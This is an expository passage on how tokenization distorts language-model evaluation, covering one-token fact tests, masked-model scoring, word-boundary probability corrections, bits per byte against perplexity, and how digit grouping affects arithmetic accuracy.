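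### Tests that admitted only one-token answers

Early tests of factual knowledge avoided the problem by using only facts with single-token answers. The best known is LAMA, which Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. It turns facts from a database into sentences with the last word hidden, such as "The capital of France is …", and counts how often the model fills the gap correctly. It tested masked models such as Google's BERT, which learn by predicting hidden tokens from the text on both sides. These models fill each gap with one token, so LAMA had to leave out facts with longer answers.

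Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, calculated how much this excluded. Of the names of 194 member countries of the United Nations, it would exclude 32% for one version of BERT, 27% for another, and 88% for RoBERTa, a later masked model. The two BERT versions differ in whether they distinguish capital letters, so "Togo" is two tokens in the first and one in the second. RoBERTa's tokenizer uses leading-space tokens, so its figure may depend on whether the count included the space before each name.

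Large shares of LAMA's own facts also had to be removed, averaging 62.9% across the types of fact for RoBERTa and 31.7% for a multilingual version of it. For facts about capitals, the shares were 89.8% and 45.8%. For facts about which instrument a musician plays, RoBERTa had no usable answers.

A tokenizer keeps names whole if they are frequent in the text it was built from, so the remaining facts tended to have well-known answers, which a model is more likely to have learned. Researchers comparing several models usually kept only the answers that were single tokens in all of them, which narrowed the selection further. Adding one model could therefore change the test for all the others. Wiland and colleagues counted how many facts the rule removed, but their counts don't measure how much it raised the scores.

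Their replacement, also called BEAR, has 7,731 facts and allows answers of any length. Each fact has a set of possible answers, each written out as a full statement. For Uganda's capital, the possible answers are Kampala, Thimphu, Buenos Aires and Bandar Seri Begawan. The model is right if it gives the true statement the highest log-likelihood. Because the rest of the sentence is the same in all four statements, comparing whole statements gives the same ranking as comparing the answers.

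BEAR uses the plain sum, which puts long names at a disadvantage. Its design limits the effect by making every answer in a set correct equally often, so a model that always chose the shortest name would score no better than one that guessed. LAMA did not balance its answers this way, and Antarctica was the correct answer to 72% of its questions about which continent a place is on. BEAR corrected several such faults in LAMA, so differences between a model's results on the two tests can't be attributed to the one-token rule alone.

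BEAR works as easily for left-to-right models, such as the GPT series, as for masked ones, and Wiland and colleagues ran it on 22 models of both kinds. The masked models needed a different method for computing a sentence's log-likelihood, and the usual one had a fault caused by the tokenizer.

### How masked models overrated split words

A left-to-right model predicts each token from the ones before it, so the product of its predictions is the probability of the sentence. A masked model's predictions don't multiply in this way, because each one already uses the words that come later. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, popularised a substitute called the pseudo-log-likelihood. The evaluator hides one token at a time, notes the log-probability that the model gives to the hidden token, and adds up the results:

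PLL(sentence) = Σ log P(token t | all other tokens in the sentence)

*A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* (Kauf and Ivanova, 2023) showed that scoring a word by hiding one token at a time overrates words of several tokens. BERT's tokenizer splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir". When the evaluator hides "so", the model still has "uven" and "ir" as context, and hardly any other beginning fits. The other pieces are similarly easy to predict, so a rare word gets a high score even where nothing else in the sentence suggests it.

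Their correction hides the piece being predicted and the later pieces of the same word. They also tried hiding the whole word at every step. The table shows which pieces of "souvenir" the model can see under each method.

| Piece to predict | Original method | Later pieces hidden | Whole word hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| so | uven, ir | none | none |
| uven | so, ir | so | none |
| ir | so, uven | so, uven | none |

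When the later pieces of a word are hidden, the model has to predict the word from left to right, as GPT-2 would, while still seeing the rest of the sentence on both sides. Hiding the whole word removes too much context, because the model then has to guess a later piece such as "ir" without knowing how the word begins.

Kauf and Ivanova tested the methods on 782 pairs of simple sentences, such as "The traveler lost the souvenir". Longer sentences should on average be less probable, but under the original method BERT gave higher scores to sentences with more tokens. With the correction, it gave them lower scores. The correction also brought the scores of single words closer to their frequency in English and made BERT's sentence scores agree much better with GPT-2's. BERT's tokenizer splits almost 20% of the words in these sentences. On two collections of more ordinary text, where it splits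 8%, the improvements were smaller.

The effect on benchmark scores was smaller still. *BLiMP* (2019) tests grammar with minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical. It has 67 types of pair with 1,000 examples each, and a model passes an example if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher score. The correction raised accuracy from 84.2% to 84.7% for the smaller of two BERT models and from 84.8% to 85.0% for the larger. The two RoBERTa models gained 1.3 points and 1.0 point, which fits with RoBERTa's tokenizer splitting more words. Most of the inflation cancels out because the two sentences in a pair share most of what makes them improbable. Salazar and colleagues had reported that masked models beat GPT-2 on BLiMP by up to 3.9 points, and the correction doesn't weaken that result because it raises the masked models' scores.

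This fault now matters mainly when reading older papers, including studies of social bias that used the original method. Most current language models predict from left to right, and adding up their log-probabilities avoids it. Researchers who still score masked models can use the corrected version, as BEAR does.

### Where a word ends

Left-to-right models have a different problem, which is that the product of a word's token probabilities includes the probability of longer words that begin with the same tokens, as with "mat" and "matron" earlier. Oh and Schuler prove that the probabilities of all possible next words can therefore add up to more than one. In their extreme case, a model assigns a probability of 1 to "_mat" and then to "ron", so "mat" and "matron" both get a probability of 1.

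Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, found the same problem at the same time and derived the same correction. A boundary here means that the next token begins with a space or that the text ends. The derivation has three steps:

1. The probability that a text starts with the context followed by the complete word is P(context) × P(word's tokens | context) × P(boundary | context, word).
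2. The context also has to end in a complete word. The probability that a text starts with it and then reaches a boundary is P(context) × P(boundary | context).
3. Dividing the first by the second cancels P(context) and gives the probability of the word.

P(word | context) = P(word's tokens | context) × P(boundary | context, word) / P(boundary | context)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next token after "I was a" is certain to begin with a space, and that "_mat" has a probability of 0.010. After "_mat", the model gives "ron" a probability of 0.9 and a word boundary 0.1. The standard calculation gives "mat" 0.010 and "matron" 0.009. These total 0.019, but words beginning with "_mat" can total only 0.010. If "matron" is certain to be followed by a boundary, the correction leaves it at 0.009 and lowers "mat" to 0.001. The two then total 0.010, and "matron", the sensible word here, ranks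 first.

The correction needs no extra run of the model, because the next-token probabilities already include the probability of a boundary. It is usually unnecessary if the tokenizer puts an end marker on the last token of each word, as in the toy vocabulary built from "low" and "newest", because the ordinary product is then already right. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a word. If only spaces are boundaries, "mat" followed by a full stop is a different word from "mat". If punctuation is also a boundary, the set of boundary tokens has to include it.

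The correction almost disappears over a whole sentence, because the boundary probability after each word appears in that word's numerator and in the next word's denominator, so all but the first and last cancel. Sentence totals on a test like BLiMP therefore barely change, though the probabilities of individual words can change a lot. The same reasoning applies to short answers on a benchmark. Adding up the log probabilities of the tokens in "New York" also counts texts that continue with "New York Times", so an answer can never score lower than a longer candidate that begins with it. Multiplying by the probability that the answer stops there excludes those continuations. The correction's denominator is the same for every candidate after a given prompt, so the evaluator can ignore it.

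The correction has had its clearest effect in psycholinguistics, where researchers use a model's surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, to predict how long people take to read the word. Garden-path sentences are a demanding test because they lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation. In "After the guests left the room turned cold", most readers take "the room" as what the guests left, and have to start again at "turned". A comma after "left" removes the difficulty, and the extra reading time without the comma is the garden-path effect.

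Oh and Schuler estimated this effect using GPT-2 models of several sizes. They fitted the relation between surprisal and reading time on about a million measurements from ordinary sentences, then used it to predict reading times for 24 garden-path sentences, with and without the comma. With the correction, the predicted effect was smaller on the two words after the critical one, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one comparison. They found no such decrease on the critical word itself.

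These results come from the space before "turned". After "the room", GPT-2 gives a comma a high probability and a space a low one. The standard calculation counts this improbable space as part of "turned", which exaggerates the surprisal of the critical word. The correction counts the space as part of "room" instead, which lowers the surprisal of "turned" and raises that of "room". The two changes offset each other in the predicted reading time of "turned", because that also depends on the surprisal of the words before it. Earlier studies had found that language models predict much less garden-path difficulty than people have, and with the corrected probabilities the models predict even less.

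For ordinary reading, Oh and Schuler found that corrected surprisal predicted reading times slightly worse, while Pimentel and Meister found that it predicted them slightly better. The improvement was significant for only a few individual models but consistent across models on all four of Pimentel and Meister's datasets. Two of the datasets appear in both papers, and Oh and Schuler suspect that the disagreement comes from the other variables in the regressions. Pimentel and Meister also repeated a study of whether predictable words tend to be short, and its main conclusions held. The correction follows from the definition of a word's probability, so neither result about reading times is a reason to accept or reject it. Human reading times may not track that probability very closely.

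### Sentence pairs with unequal token counts

The two sentences in a minimal pair can differ in token count even though they are nearly the same. One may have an extra word, or they may have equal numbers of words but the tokenizer splits an unusual form in one of them. This raises the question of whether the sentence with more tokens scores lower because of its length.

*How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) found that, on two benchmarks, the accuracy of methods that compare sentence probabilities varied with the difference in token count between the sentences in a pair. The paper also tested a method that asks the model whether a sentence is acceptable and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Its accuracy had a correlation with the difference in token count that was much closer to zero, as expected, since the scored answer is the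 same short word however long the sentence is. The correlation for the other methods doesn't prove that token count caused the errors, because pairs with very different lengths may also test harder points of grammar.

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022), an earlier study, looked for the bias and mostly did not find it. It used 40 pairs of sentences for each model, constructed so that two models disagreed about which sentence was more probable, and checked whether the sentence a model rejected tended to have more tokens. Some models showed a possible bias, but there was no general pattern, and GPT-2 seemed to favour sentences with more tokens. The GPT-2 result may be weak evidence about GPT-2 itself, because each pair also reflects the preferences of the other model.

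Splitting a word into more tokens does not have to lower its sum. "Souvenir" had a sum of −2.9 as three tokens, and an ideal model would also give it −2.9 as one. Rare words have more tokens and lower probabilities mainly because they are rare. But *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) found that the way a tokenizer splits text affects the probabilities that trained models assign. The bias appeared with different tokenizers and did not seem to shrink during training, even in the largest models tested. A sum therefore depends on the tokenizer, but less than a mean per token does.

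The choice of score can matter far more than these small biases suggest. In *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 508 pairs of Romanian sentences and scored them in four ways. One of the scores, SLOR, adjusts for word frequency as well as length. It takes the log-probability of the sentence, subtracts the log-probability its tokens would have based on their frequencies alone, and divides the result by the number of tokens. The table shows accuracy in percent; random guessing would give 50%.

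| Model | Sum | Mean per token | Mean per word | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 1 million words of training text | 53.0 | 64.9 | 55.1 | 64.6 |
| GPT-2 design, 10 million words | 63.2 | 73.4 | 61.8 | 72.5 |
| RoGPT2, fully trained | 93.9 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 90.4 |
| RoBERT, fully trained masked model | 92.5 | 90.7 | 91.9 | 92.3 |

The smallest model seems to have learned almost no grammar when scored by the sum, but a fair amount when scored by the mean per token. RoGPT2, by contrast, scores 6.7 points lower under the mean than under the sum. A likely reason is that a well-trained model gives a very low probability to the token where the sentence goes wrong. The sum keeps this penalty in full, while the mean divides it by the number of tokens. In a weak model the penalty is small, so differences in length can outweigh it in the sum.

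Dividing the score by the number of words instead of tokens gave the small models little or no benefit. This suggests that their gain from the mean per token came from how the tokenizer split words, not from sentence length. The scores alone don't show whether the mean per token removed an unfair penalty from the correct sentences or gave them a bonus for containing words with more pieces. The scoring method also changes which fully trained model comes first. RoGPT2 leads under the sum and RoBERT under SLOR, both by small margins.

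Popa and colleagues use SLOR for their main results and cite earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Tjuatja and colleagues, as evidence that such adjustments can change the outcome of minimal-pair tests. In a 2017 comparison they also cite, SLOR predicted people's sentence ratings better than the other scores tested. That supports using SLOR to model human judgments, but it doesn't make SLOR the best measure of what a model has learned, and RoGPT2 did better without it.

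### Summing or dividing by length

The case for the sum is that it reflects what the model predicts. If a model gives "gift" 13.5% and "souvenir" 5.5%, it will write "gift" about two and a half times as often, so a low score for a long answer is not an error. The sum, together with the probability that the answer ends there, is the right score for finding which candidate the model is most likely to produce. It suits tests whose answers are names or single words, and sentence pairs that differ only at the point being tested.

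Many benchmarks are meant to find out which answer the model treats as correct, but an answer's probability also depends on its length and wording. A full explanation can be phrased in many ways, so it is less probable than a two-word answer even when the explanation is right and the two-word answer is wrong. Even a single word's score depends partly on how many synonyms it has, as Kauf and Ivanova note, so "computer" loses some of its probability to "laptop". Dividing the score by the answer's length in bytes roughly corrects for length but not for synonyms. The result shows which answer is most predictable for its length, which is a reasonable substitute when the candidates are sentences of varying length. It can mislead if the correct answers tend to be longer, since part of the score then rewards length.

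A third score deals with both problems more directly. Biderman and colleagues describe it as a form of mutual information and call it nonstandard, though their library offers it:

score = log P(answer | question) − log P(answer | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt can be empty or the word "Answer:". Suppose "gift" scores −4.0 after the neutral prompt and "souvenir" −9.0. The question about the traveler then raises "gift" by 2.0 and "souvenir" by 6.1, so "souvenir" gets the higher final score. The tokenizer splits each answer the same way after both prompts, which cancels out much of the effect of the split, along with that of length and rarity. This score measures how strongly the question points to an answer, so the top-scoring answer can be one that the model would almost never write.

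## Can likelihoods be compared between models with different tokenizers?

Ranking candidate answers means comparing probabilities within one model. Researchers also compare probabilities between models, usually by measuring how well each one predicts the same body of text. The traditional measure is perplexity, which Biderman and colleagues define as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. For a text of N tokens:

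perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token t | earlier tokens))

A model that always spread its probability evenly over 16 tokens would have a perplexity of 16, and lower is better. A token with a probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the model's total log loss on a text, and a token with a probability of 1/16 adds four. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average number of bits per token.

Suppose two models give a text of 6,000 bytes exactly the same probability, but their tokenizers split it differently.

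| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total log loss | 4,800 bits | 4,800 bits |
| Tokens | 1,200 | 1,600 |
| Bits per token | 4 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 16 | 8 |
| Bits per byte | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Suppose models A and B predict a text equally well, but B's tokenizer splits it into more tokens. B's per-token perplexity could then be half of A's, because each of its tokens is easier to predict on average.

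The remedy is to divide the total loss by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Bagdasaryan, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Tokenizer for Free with Private Federated Learning*, divide by the number of words. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, a forum post, converts every model's perplexity to a common token count, which here would raise model B's to 16. The most common choice is bits per byte:

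bits per byte = total log loss in bits / bytes = tokens per byte × bits per token

Bits per byte is suited to comparing models on the same text, but not to comparing results between languages, because a Hindi letter takes up three bytes and an English letter takes up one. On a given text, bits per character differs from bits per byte only by a constant factor.

Biderman and colleagues call bits per byte "tokenization-agnostic", and many recent papers describe it similarly. Fewer bits per byte also means a smaller compressed file, because a compression program that uses the model's predictions can store the text in about as many bits as the total loss.

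Studies of tokenizers often rely on bits per byte. *Objective vs. Search* (Yavuz, Meister and Pimentel, 2026) compared four ways of building a vocabulary. Two merge short tokens into longer ones, as byte-pair encoding does, and the other two start from a large vocabulary and remove tokens. Models with merging tokenizers needed fewer bits per byte in nearly every setting, but they showed no consistent advantage on the grammar test BLiMP.

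### Untrained models do not tie

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) argue in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them* that bits per byte depends on the tokenizer. They test this with untrained models, which should all get the same score if a measure removes the tokenizer's influence.

With the methods that developers now use to set a large model's initial weights, an untrained model spreads its probability almost evenly over its vocabulary. Each token then costs log₂ V bits, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Two cases can be worked out by hand:

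- A vocabulary of 256 one-byte tokens gives 1 token per byte × 8 bits per token = 8 bits per byte.
- A vocabulary of 65,536 tokens that average four bytes on the text gives 0.25 tokens per byte × 16 bits per token = 4 bits per byte.

The larger vocabulary halves the score, although neither model has learned anything. The score falls because the merging algorithm used the tokenizer's training text to fill the vocabulary with sequences that are common in real text, so tokens can average four bytes. Guessing evenly among these common words and fragments already makes ordinary text more probable than random bytes. A larger vocabulary alone would not lower the score. There are exactly 65,536 possible pairs of bytes, and a tokenizer that cut text into such pairs would score 0.5 × 16 = 8 bits per byte again.

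A larger vocabulary lowers the number of tokens per byte but raises the number of bits per token. Going from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens raises the bits per token from 15 to 16, so it lowers the number of bits per byte only if it removes more than one token in 16. Schaeffer and Koyejo tried every vocabulary size from 256 to about a million on English web text. The untrained score was lowest at 24,114 tokens, with 3.24 bits per byte, and rose to 3.93 at the largest size. The size with the lowest score was 504 for Hindi, 8,271 for program code and 117,360 for Russian, and Chinese had no minimum in the range they tested. An evaluator therefore can't correct for the effect by using one vocabulary size for every kind of text.

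The method of building the vocabulary matters too. SuperBPE is a version of byte-pair encoding that can merge across spaces. Its developers released a SuperBPE tokenizer and an ordinary one, each with about 200,000 tokens. On English text, untrained models with these two tokenizers differ by 0.88 bits per byte.

That gap is larger than the loss of many trained models. In TokEval, a set of models that Meister released in 2026 to compare tokenizers, no model scored above 0.84 bits per byte on held-out text. Training must therefore remove most of an initial gap this large. The test proves that the tokenizer contributes to the score, but it can't show how much of the difference between two trained models comes from it.

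### Fewer bits and better answers

Schaeffer and Koyejo also dispute the assumption that a model with fewer bits per byte is a better model. On MMLU with lettered answers, their untrained models give every option the same probability or favor the first, and the scoring program breaks ties by taking the first. Accuracy is therefore 22.95% at every vocabulary size, the share of questions whose answer is A. Across those sizes, the bits per byte of the correct answers vary from 4.34 to 10.00.

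For trained models, they used part of the TokEval set, in which one network design was trained with 85 tokenizers on the same documents in the same order. They measured each model's bits per byte on the text of four benchmarks, including the reference answers, and correlated it with the model's score on the same benchmark. If models with fewer bits per byte reliably scored better, the correlations would be close to −1.

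| Benchmark | Task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Grammar | +0.02 |
| MBPP | Programming | −0.22 |
| HumanEval | Programming | −0.28 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | −0.30 |

Random variation between training runs weakens these correlations but does not fully explain why they are so weak. The researchers estimate that, even with this variation, the correlations could have reached maximum sizes of between 0.51 and 0.90, and each observed value is less than half of its maximum. A narrower objection is that these models are all close in ability. Models that differ in size and training data can show a much stronger relation, as in earlier work that Schaeffer and Koyejo cite. Their own result applies to choosing between tokenizers for otherwise similar models.

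Limisiewicz, a tokenization researcher, replied that bits per byte is a good early signal of performance when measured on held-out text from the training mixture. The rank correlation between bits per byte and score supports this for GSM8K, at −0.65, but it is only −0.26, −0.16 and +0.11 for the other three benchmarks. When bits per byte was measured on multilingual text, models with higher values did better on BLiMP and MBPP. Schaeffer and Koyejo object that a correlation between the loss on one text and the score on another doesn't show that the loss measures the skill. That is true, but a developer who only wants to forecast scores doesn't need the loss to measure the skill. The stronger objection is that the forecast worked well for only one of the four benchmarks.

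### What an answer's bits pay for

To explain why bits and scores come apart, Schaeffer and Koyejo split the cost of a correct answer into three terms:

cost of the correct answer = format term + decision term + rendering term

The probability of the exact answer is the product of three probabilities, and the negative logarithm of each is one term. The format term comes from the probability that the model gives one of the offered options instead of some other text. The decision term comes from the probability that it gives the correct option, given that it gives one of them. The rendering term comes from the probability that it uses the exact wording, given that it gives the correct option.

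Suppose a model has a 1/16 chance of replying with one of the options. If it does, it has a 1/2 chance of choosing "breathing mask", the correct one, and then a 1/4 chance of using exactly those words rather than "a breathing mask" or "the mask". The terms are 4 bits, 1 bit and 2 bits, which total 7. If another tokenizer raised the first probability from 1/16 to 1/4, the total would fall to 5 bits, but the model would choose the same option.

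Accuracy on a multiple-choice test depends only on how the model divides its probability among the options, which the decision term measures. Accuracy uses only part of that information, because it depends on whether the correct option gets the most probability. Two models that each give the correct option 40% have the same decision term, but a model that gives each of three other options 20% answers correctly, while a model that gives a wrong option 50% answers incorrectly.

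The researchers computed the terms for 49 models from TokEval and a similar set, TokSuite. On four benchmarks, they scored both the option letters and the full answer texts. The evaluator accepts only one wording of each option, so the rendering term is zero. In all 16 combinations of model set, benchmark and scoring method, the format term accounted for more of the difference between tokenizers than the decision term. With full answer texts, the decision term rose by an average of only 0.03 to 0.46 bits for each one-bit rise in the total.

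The highest figure, 0.46, comes from HellaSwag, where the models pick the right ending for a passage. People wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a model that predicts human writing well has an advantage even without the passage. The total loss and the decision term therefore fall together.

Splitting the loss can also show which part tracks accuracy most closely. Across the TokEval tokenizers, accuracy on a set of easy science questions had a rank correlation of −0.89 with the decision term but only −0.37 with the total loss. On MMLU, the correlations were nearly equal, at −0.43 and −0.47, so the decision term is not always the better predictor of accuracy.

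For mathematics problems and programming tasks, the rendering term is no longer zero, and the split can't be computed exactly because too many different texts lead to the same correct result. For example, a program that passes every test gets full marks even if the model assigned a very low probability to the reference solution.

### The unigram-normalized loss

Some researchers compare tokenizers with a different measure, the unigram-normalized loss. It divides the probability that the model gives each token by that token's overall frequency in the text, then averages the negative logarithms of these ratios. If "_the" makes up 5% of all tokens and the model gives it a probability of 50% where it occurs, the ratio is 10, a tenfold improvement over using the token's frequency alone. Roh and colleagues proposed the measure in 2020, and Tao and colleagues used it in 2024 to estimate the best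 vocabulary size for models of different sizes.

Schaeffer and Koyejo show that the measure can be rewritten as

unigram-normalized loss = bytes per token × (model's bits per byte − unigram model's bits per byte)

where the unigram model predicts every token from its frequency alone, ignoring context. All three quantities on the right change with the tokenizer. The factor of bytes per token also brings back the division by token count that made perplexity unsuitable.

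Tao and colleagues had supported their measure with its correlation of 0.989 with bits per character across their training runs. But those runs included models with 33 million to 1.13 billion parameters, not counting their vocabularies, and larger models do better on both measures, which is enough to produce a high correlation. When Schaeffer and Koyejo read the 56 points off the published graph and subtracted the average for each model size, the correlation fell to 0.057. Within single sizes, it ranged from −0.61 to +0.48.

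The choice of measure also changes the recommended vocabulary size. At every model size, bits per character was lowest for the largest vocabulary tested, 96,256 tokens, while the unigram-normalized loss was lowest between 10,240 and 48,128. Tao and colleagues had also trained a model with their predicted best vocabulary, 35,000 tokens, and it scored 0.6 points higher on average than one with 32,000. That is weak support, because they trained only one model with each vocabulary and their formula predicts almost the same loss for both. Schaeffer and Koyejo also found a units error in the released code, and correcting it lowers the predicted best size to about 20,000.

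### Three properties that no measure can combine

Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that these conflicts have no complete solution. They list three properties that a measure for comparing tokenizers should have:

- **Only the truth scores best.** With a given tokenizer, a model that predicts the true probabilities of texts gets a better expected score than any model that predicts something else.
- **Same predictions, same score.** If two models give every text the same probability, they get the same score, however their tokenizers split it.
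- **Untrained models tie.** Models that have learned nothing get the same score under every tokenizer.

The proof supposes that a measure has all three properties and derives a contradiction. It also assumes that the untrained models for the two tokenizers, A and B, make different predictions.

1. Take texts whose true probabilities are exactly those that A's untrained model predicts.
2. Build a copycat model that uses tokenizer A but gives every text the probability that B's untrained model gives it.
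3. A's untrained model must score better than the copycat, because only the truth scores best.
4. The copycat must score the same as B's untrained model, because their predictions are the same.
5. A's untrained model therefore scores better than B's, so the untrained models do not tie.

Step 2 requires a model that can make the copycat's predictions, but such a model may need to be far larger than any real network. The table shows which properties each measure has.

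| Measure | Only the truth scores best | Same predictions, same score | Untrained models tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | Yes | No | No |
| Bits per byte | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bits per byte minus the untrained model's | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unigram-normalized loss | Yes | No | Yes, if the unigram model counts as untrained |

Subtracting a model's untrained score shows how much the model improved in training, rather than how well it predicts text. Suppose that training brings both models from the earlier example down to 1 bit per byte. They now compress the text equally well, but the subtraction puts the byte-level model far ahead, because the model with 256 tokens has improved by 7 bits per byte and the one with 65,536 tokens by 3.

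### If the question is only compression

Most of the case against bits per byte doesn't apply when comparing how many bits systems need to encode a text. The untrained model with 65,536 tokens would produce a file half as long as the untrained model with 256 would, and a measure of compression should count that advantage. The weak correlations with task scores don't matter for this purpose either. Schaeffer and Koyejo agree that bits per byte measures compression well, and say that several of the papers they criticize use it that way.

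The disagreement is partly about what "agnostic" means. Bits per byte, unlike perplexity, gives the same predictions the same score however the text is tokenized. But a difference in bits per byte between two models can still come from their tokenizers rather than their networks. This matters most when researchers compare a model that reads single bytes with one that reads tokens, because before training the byte model scores about 8 bits per byte, while a model with an English tokenizer can score below 4.

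Dividing by bytes also doesn't equalize how much text the models can see. The library of Biderman and colleagues cuts long documents into separate windows of the model's maximum length, measured in tokens. Words at the start of a window are harder to predict because little or no text precedes them. A tokenizer with longer tokens fits more text into each window, so fewer words fall at the start of one. This advantage can count as part of the result when measuring how well the whole system compresses text, but it biases a comparison of two network designs.

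### Adding up every tokenization

Even as a measure of compression, bits per byte normally leaves something out. Evaluators compute it from the canonical tokenization alone, but a string's true probability also includes its other tokenizations:

P(string) = Σ P(token sequence), over all sequences that spell the string

Leaving terms out of the sum can only lower the string's estimated probability, so the usual bits-per-byte figure is slightly too high. No practical method can compute the exact sum for long texts. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* proves that the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

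Researchers therefore estimate the sum from samples. Sampling freely from the model and discarding whatever doesn't match the text is too slow here as well, because an improbable string rarely turns up (*Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, 2025). The usual alternative is importance sampling. Researchers draw token sequences from a simpler distribution that produces only spellings of the text, divide the model's probability for each sequence by the probability of drawing it, and average the results.

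Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, argued that evaluators should report this sum, because a model shouldn't score worse when its tokenizer splits a word badly. They trained English and German models on news and drew 128 tokenizations of each test document. On English news, perplexity per word barely changed, from 22.62 to 22.56. On abstracts of scientific papers, which were unlike the training text, it fell by 1.9%, from 179.20 to 175.87. On German web text, it fell by 0.9%.

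Some of their perplexity estimates were too high. One method gave the German web text a perplexity of 206.89, compared with 194.02 for the canonical tokenization alone. The total probability of all tokenizations can't be smaller than the probability of one of them, so the samples must have missed much of the total. Methods that always included the canonical sequence avoided this error. The estimates also improved when every occurrence of a word in a document was split the same way, since the models assigned a repeated word much lower probability if its tokens had changed.

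Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, sampled tokenizations using the language model itself, so their method works with any tokenizer. They tested GPT-2 and a 1.7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on 16 combinations of model and text. Adding up the probabilities of the different tokenizations lowered bits per character by less than 0.5% in about half the cases and by less than 2% in all of them. For GPT-2, the reduction was 0.30% on news, 0.45% on Wikipedia and 1.99% on transcribed speeches. For BLOOM, it was 0.23% on the same speeches and 1.31% on Basque. Almost all the uncertainty came from rare, complex words such as "temnospondyls". For 90% of the words in Wikipedia, the canonical split was chosen with a probability above 99.9%.

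The percentages in the two papers are not directly comparable. A 1.9% fall in perplexity from 179.20 is only about a 0.4% fall in loss, so Cao and Rimell's largest gap is no bigger than an ordinary one in Chirkova and colleagues' paper. Their figures also help explain why Vieira and colleagues found that the extra sequences made a text significantly more probable. GPT-2's gap on Wikipedia is 0.005 bits per character. Over 4,000 characters, that adds up to 20 bits, which makes the text about a million times more probable but changes its bits per character by less than half a percent.

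Such gaps rarely affect the ranking of models whose likelihoods differ widely. BLOOM needed 8% to 12% fewer bits than GPT-2 on all three kinds of text that both models were tested on, with or without summing over tokenizations. The gaps could change the ranking of two models that differ by 1% or less, especially on unusual text.

The probability of the canonical tokenization is close to that of the whole string only because developers normally train on that tokenization alone. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) shows the effect of splitting the training text at random instead. Even a model that learns this distribution perfectly must spread its probability over all the splits, so its loss on any one token sequence stays above its loss on the string. If every word had two equally likely splits, the gap would be one bit per word. For words of six bytes, counting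 the space, that is 0.17 bits per byte, more than five times the largest gap that Chirkova and colleagues found.

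## When is a gap in arithmetic, spelling or social bias really a gap in tokenization?

Models often do better on one group of numbers, words or names than on another. Tokenization is a possible cause if the tokenizer splits the two groups differently. One way to check is to compare the groups at each token count. The invented figures below give a model's accuracy on questions about people from two groups, with 100 names in each.

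| | Names of one token | Names of several tokens | All names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 85% (75 names) | 65% (25 names) | 80% |
| Group B | 85% (25 names) | 65% (75 names) | 70% |

Overall, the model scores ten points lower on group B. Within each column the groups score the same, so the whole gap comes from group B having more names that are split into several tokens. If the gap were still ten points within each column, token count would explain none of it.

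The difference between the columns can mislead too, because names split into several tokens also tend to be longer and rarer. To show that the split itself matters, a researcher has to control for length and rarity as well, or split the same text in different ways. The second approach works well for arithmetic because a number has the same value however it is split.

### How models split numbers

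GPT-3's tokenizer applied byte-pair encoding to numbers as it did to words, so frequency determined which numbers became tokens. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example of 710, which may get its own token while 711 does not. Two numbers of the same length could therefore split in different places. Many later developers instead split numbers by a fixed rule.

| Rule | 8302080 becomes | Where it occurs |
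|---|---|---|
| Single digits | 8, 3, 0, 2, 0, 8, 0 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen |
| Groups of three from the left | 830, 208, 0 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 |
| Groups of three from the right | 8, 302, 080 | Experiments |

OpenAI's recent open models also have a token for every number of one to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). Longer tokens save computation because the model reads and writes fewer tokens, but they can make addition harder.

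The digits in 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 can be grouped in threes from the right or from the left. Grouped from the right, the sum reads 8, 302, 080 plus 3, 529, 456 equals 11, 831, 536. Each token of the answer is the sum of the two tokens in the same place, plus any carry. Grouped from the left, it reads 830, 208, 0 plus 352, 945, 6 equals 118, 315, 36. The answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its tokens don't line up with theirs. The last token, "36", depends on digits from the last two tokens of both numbers.

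Singh and Strouse measured how grouping digits from the right affects GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's arithmetic on numbers of seven to nine digits. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so they forced this grouping by writing the numbers with commas. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the change raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Commas could have helped for two other reasons. One is familiarity, since numbers with commas are common in ordinary text, but an unusual separator, as in "8#302#080", worked about as well. The other is that commas add tokens, which give the model more steps of computation before it finishes the answer. The researchers tested this by adding spaces around the plus and equals signs and, in another version, by putting separators between groups counted from the left. Neither change recovered the lost accuracy.

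The errors are further evidence that the grouping was responsible. When the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 did about equally well with both groupings. When the answer was longer, as in the example, its accuracy with groups from the left fell to 8.25%. Nearly all the wrong answers had the right length, and in every one of those the first three digits were correct and the fourth, which begins the answer's second token, was wrong. More carries make addition harder for people, but they made no clear difference here.

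Singh and Strouse counted only 81 other errors across the two groupings. In 75 of them, the last digit of a token was off by one. That digit receives the carry from the next token, so missing a carry or adding one that wasn't needed would produce this mistake.

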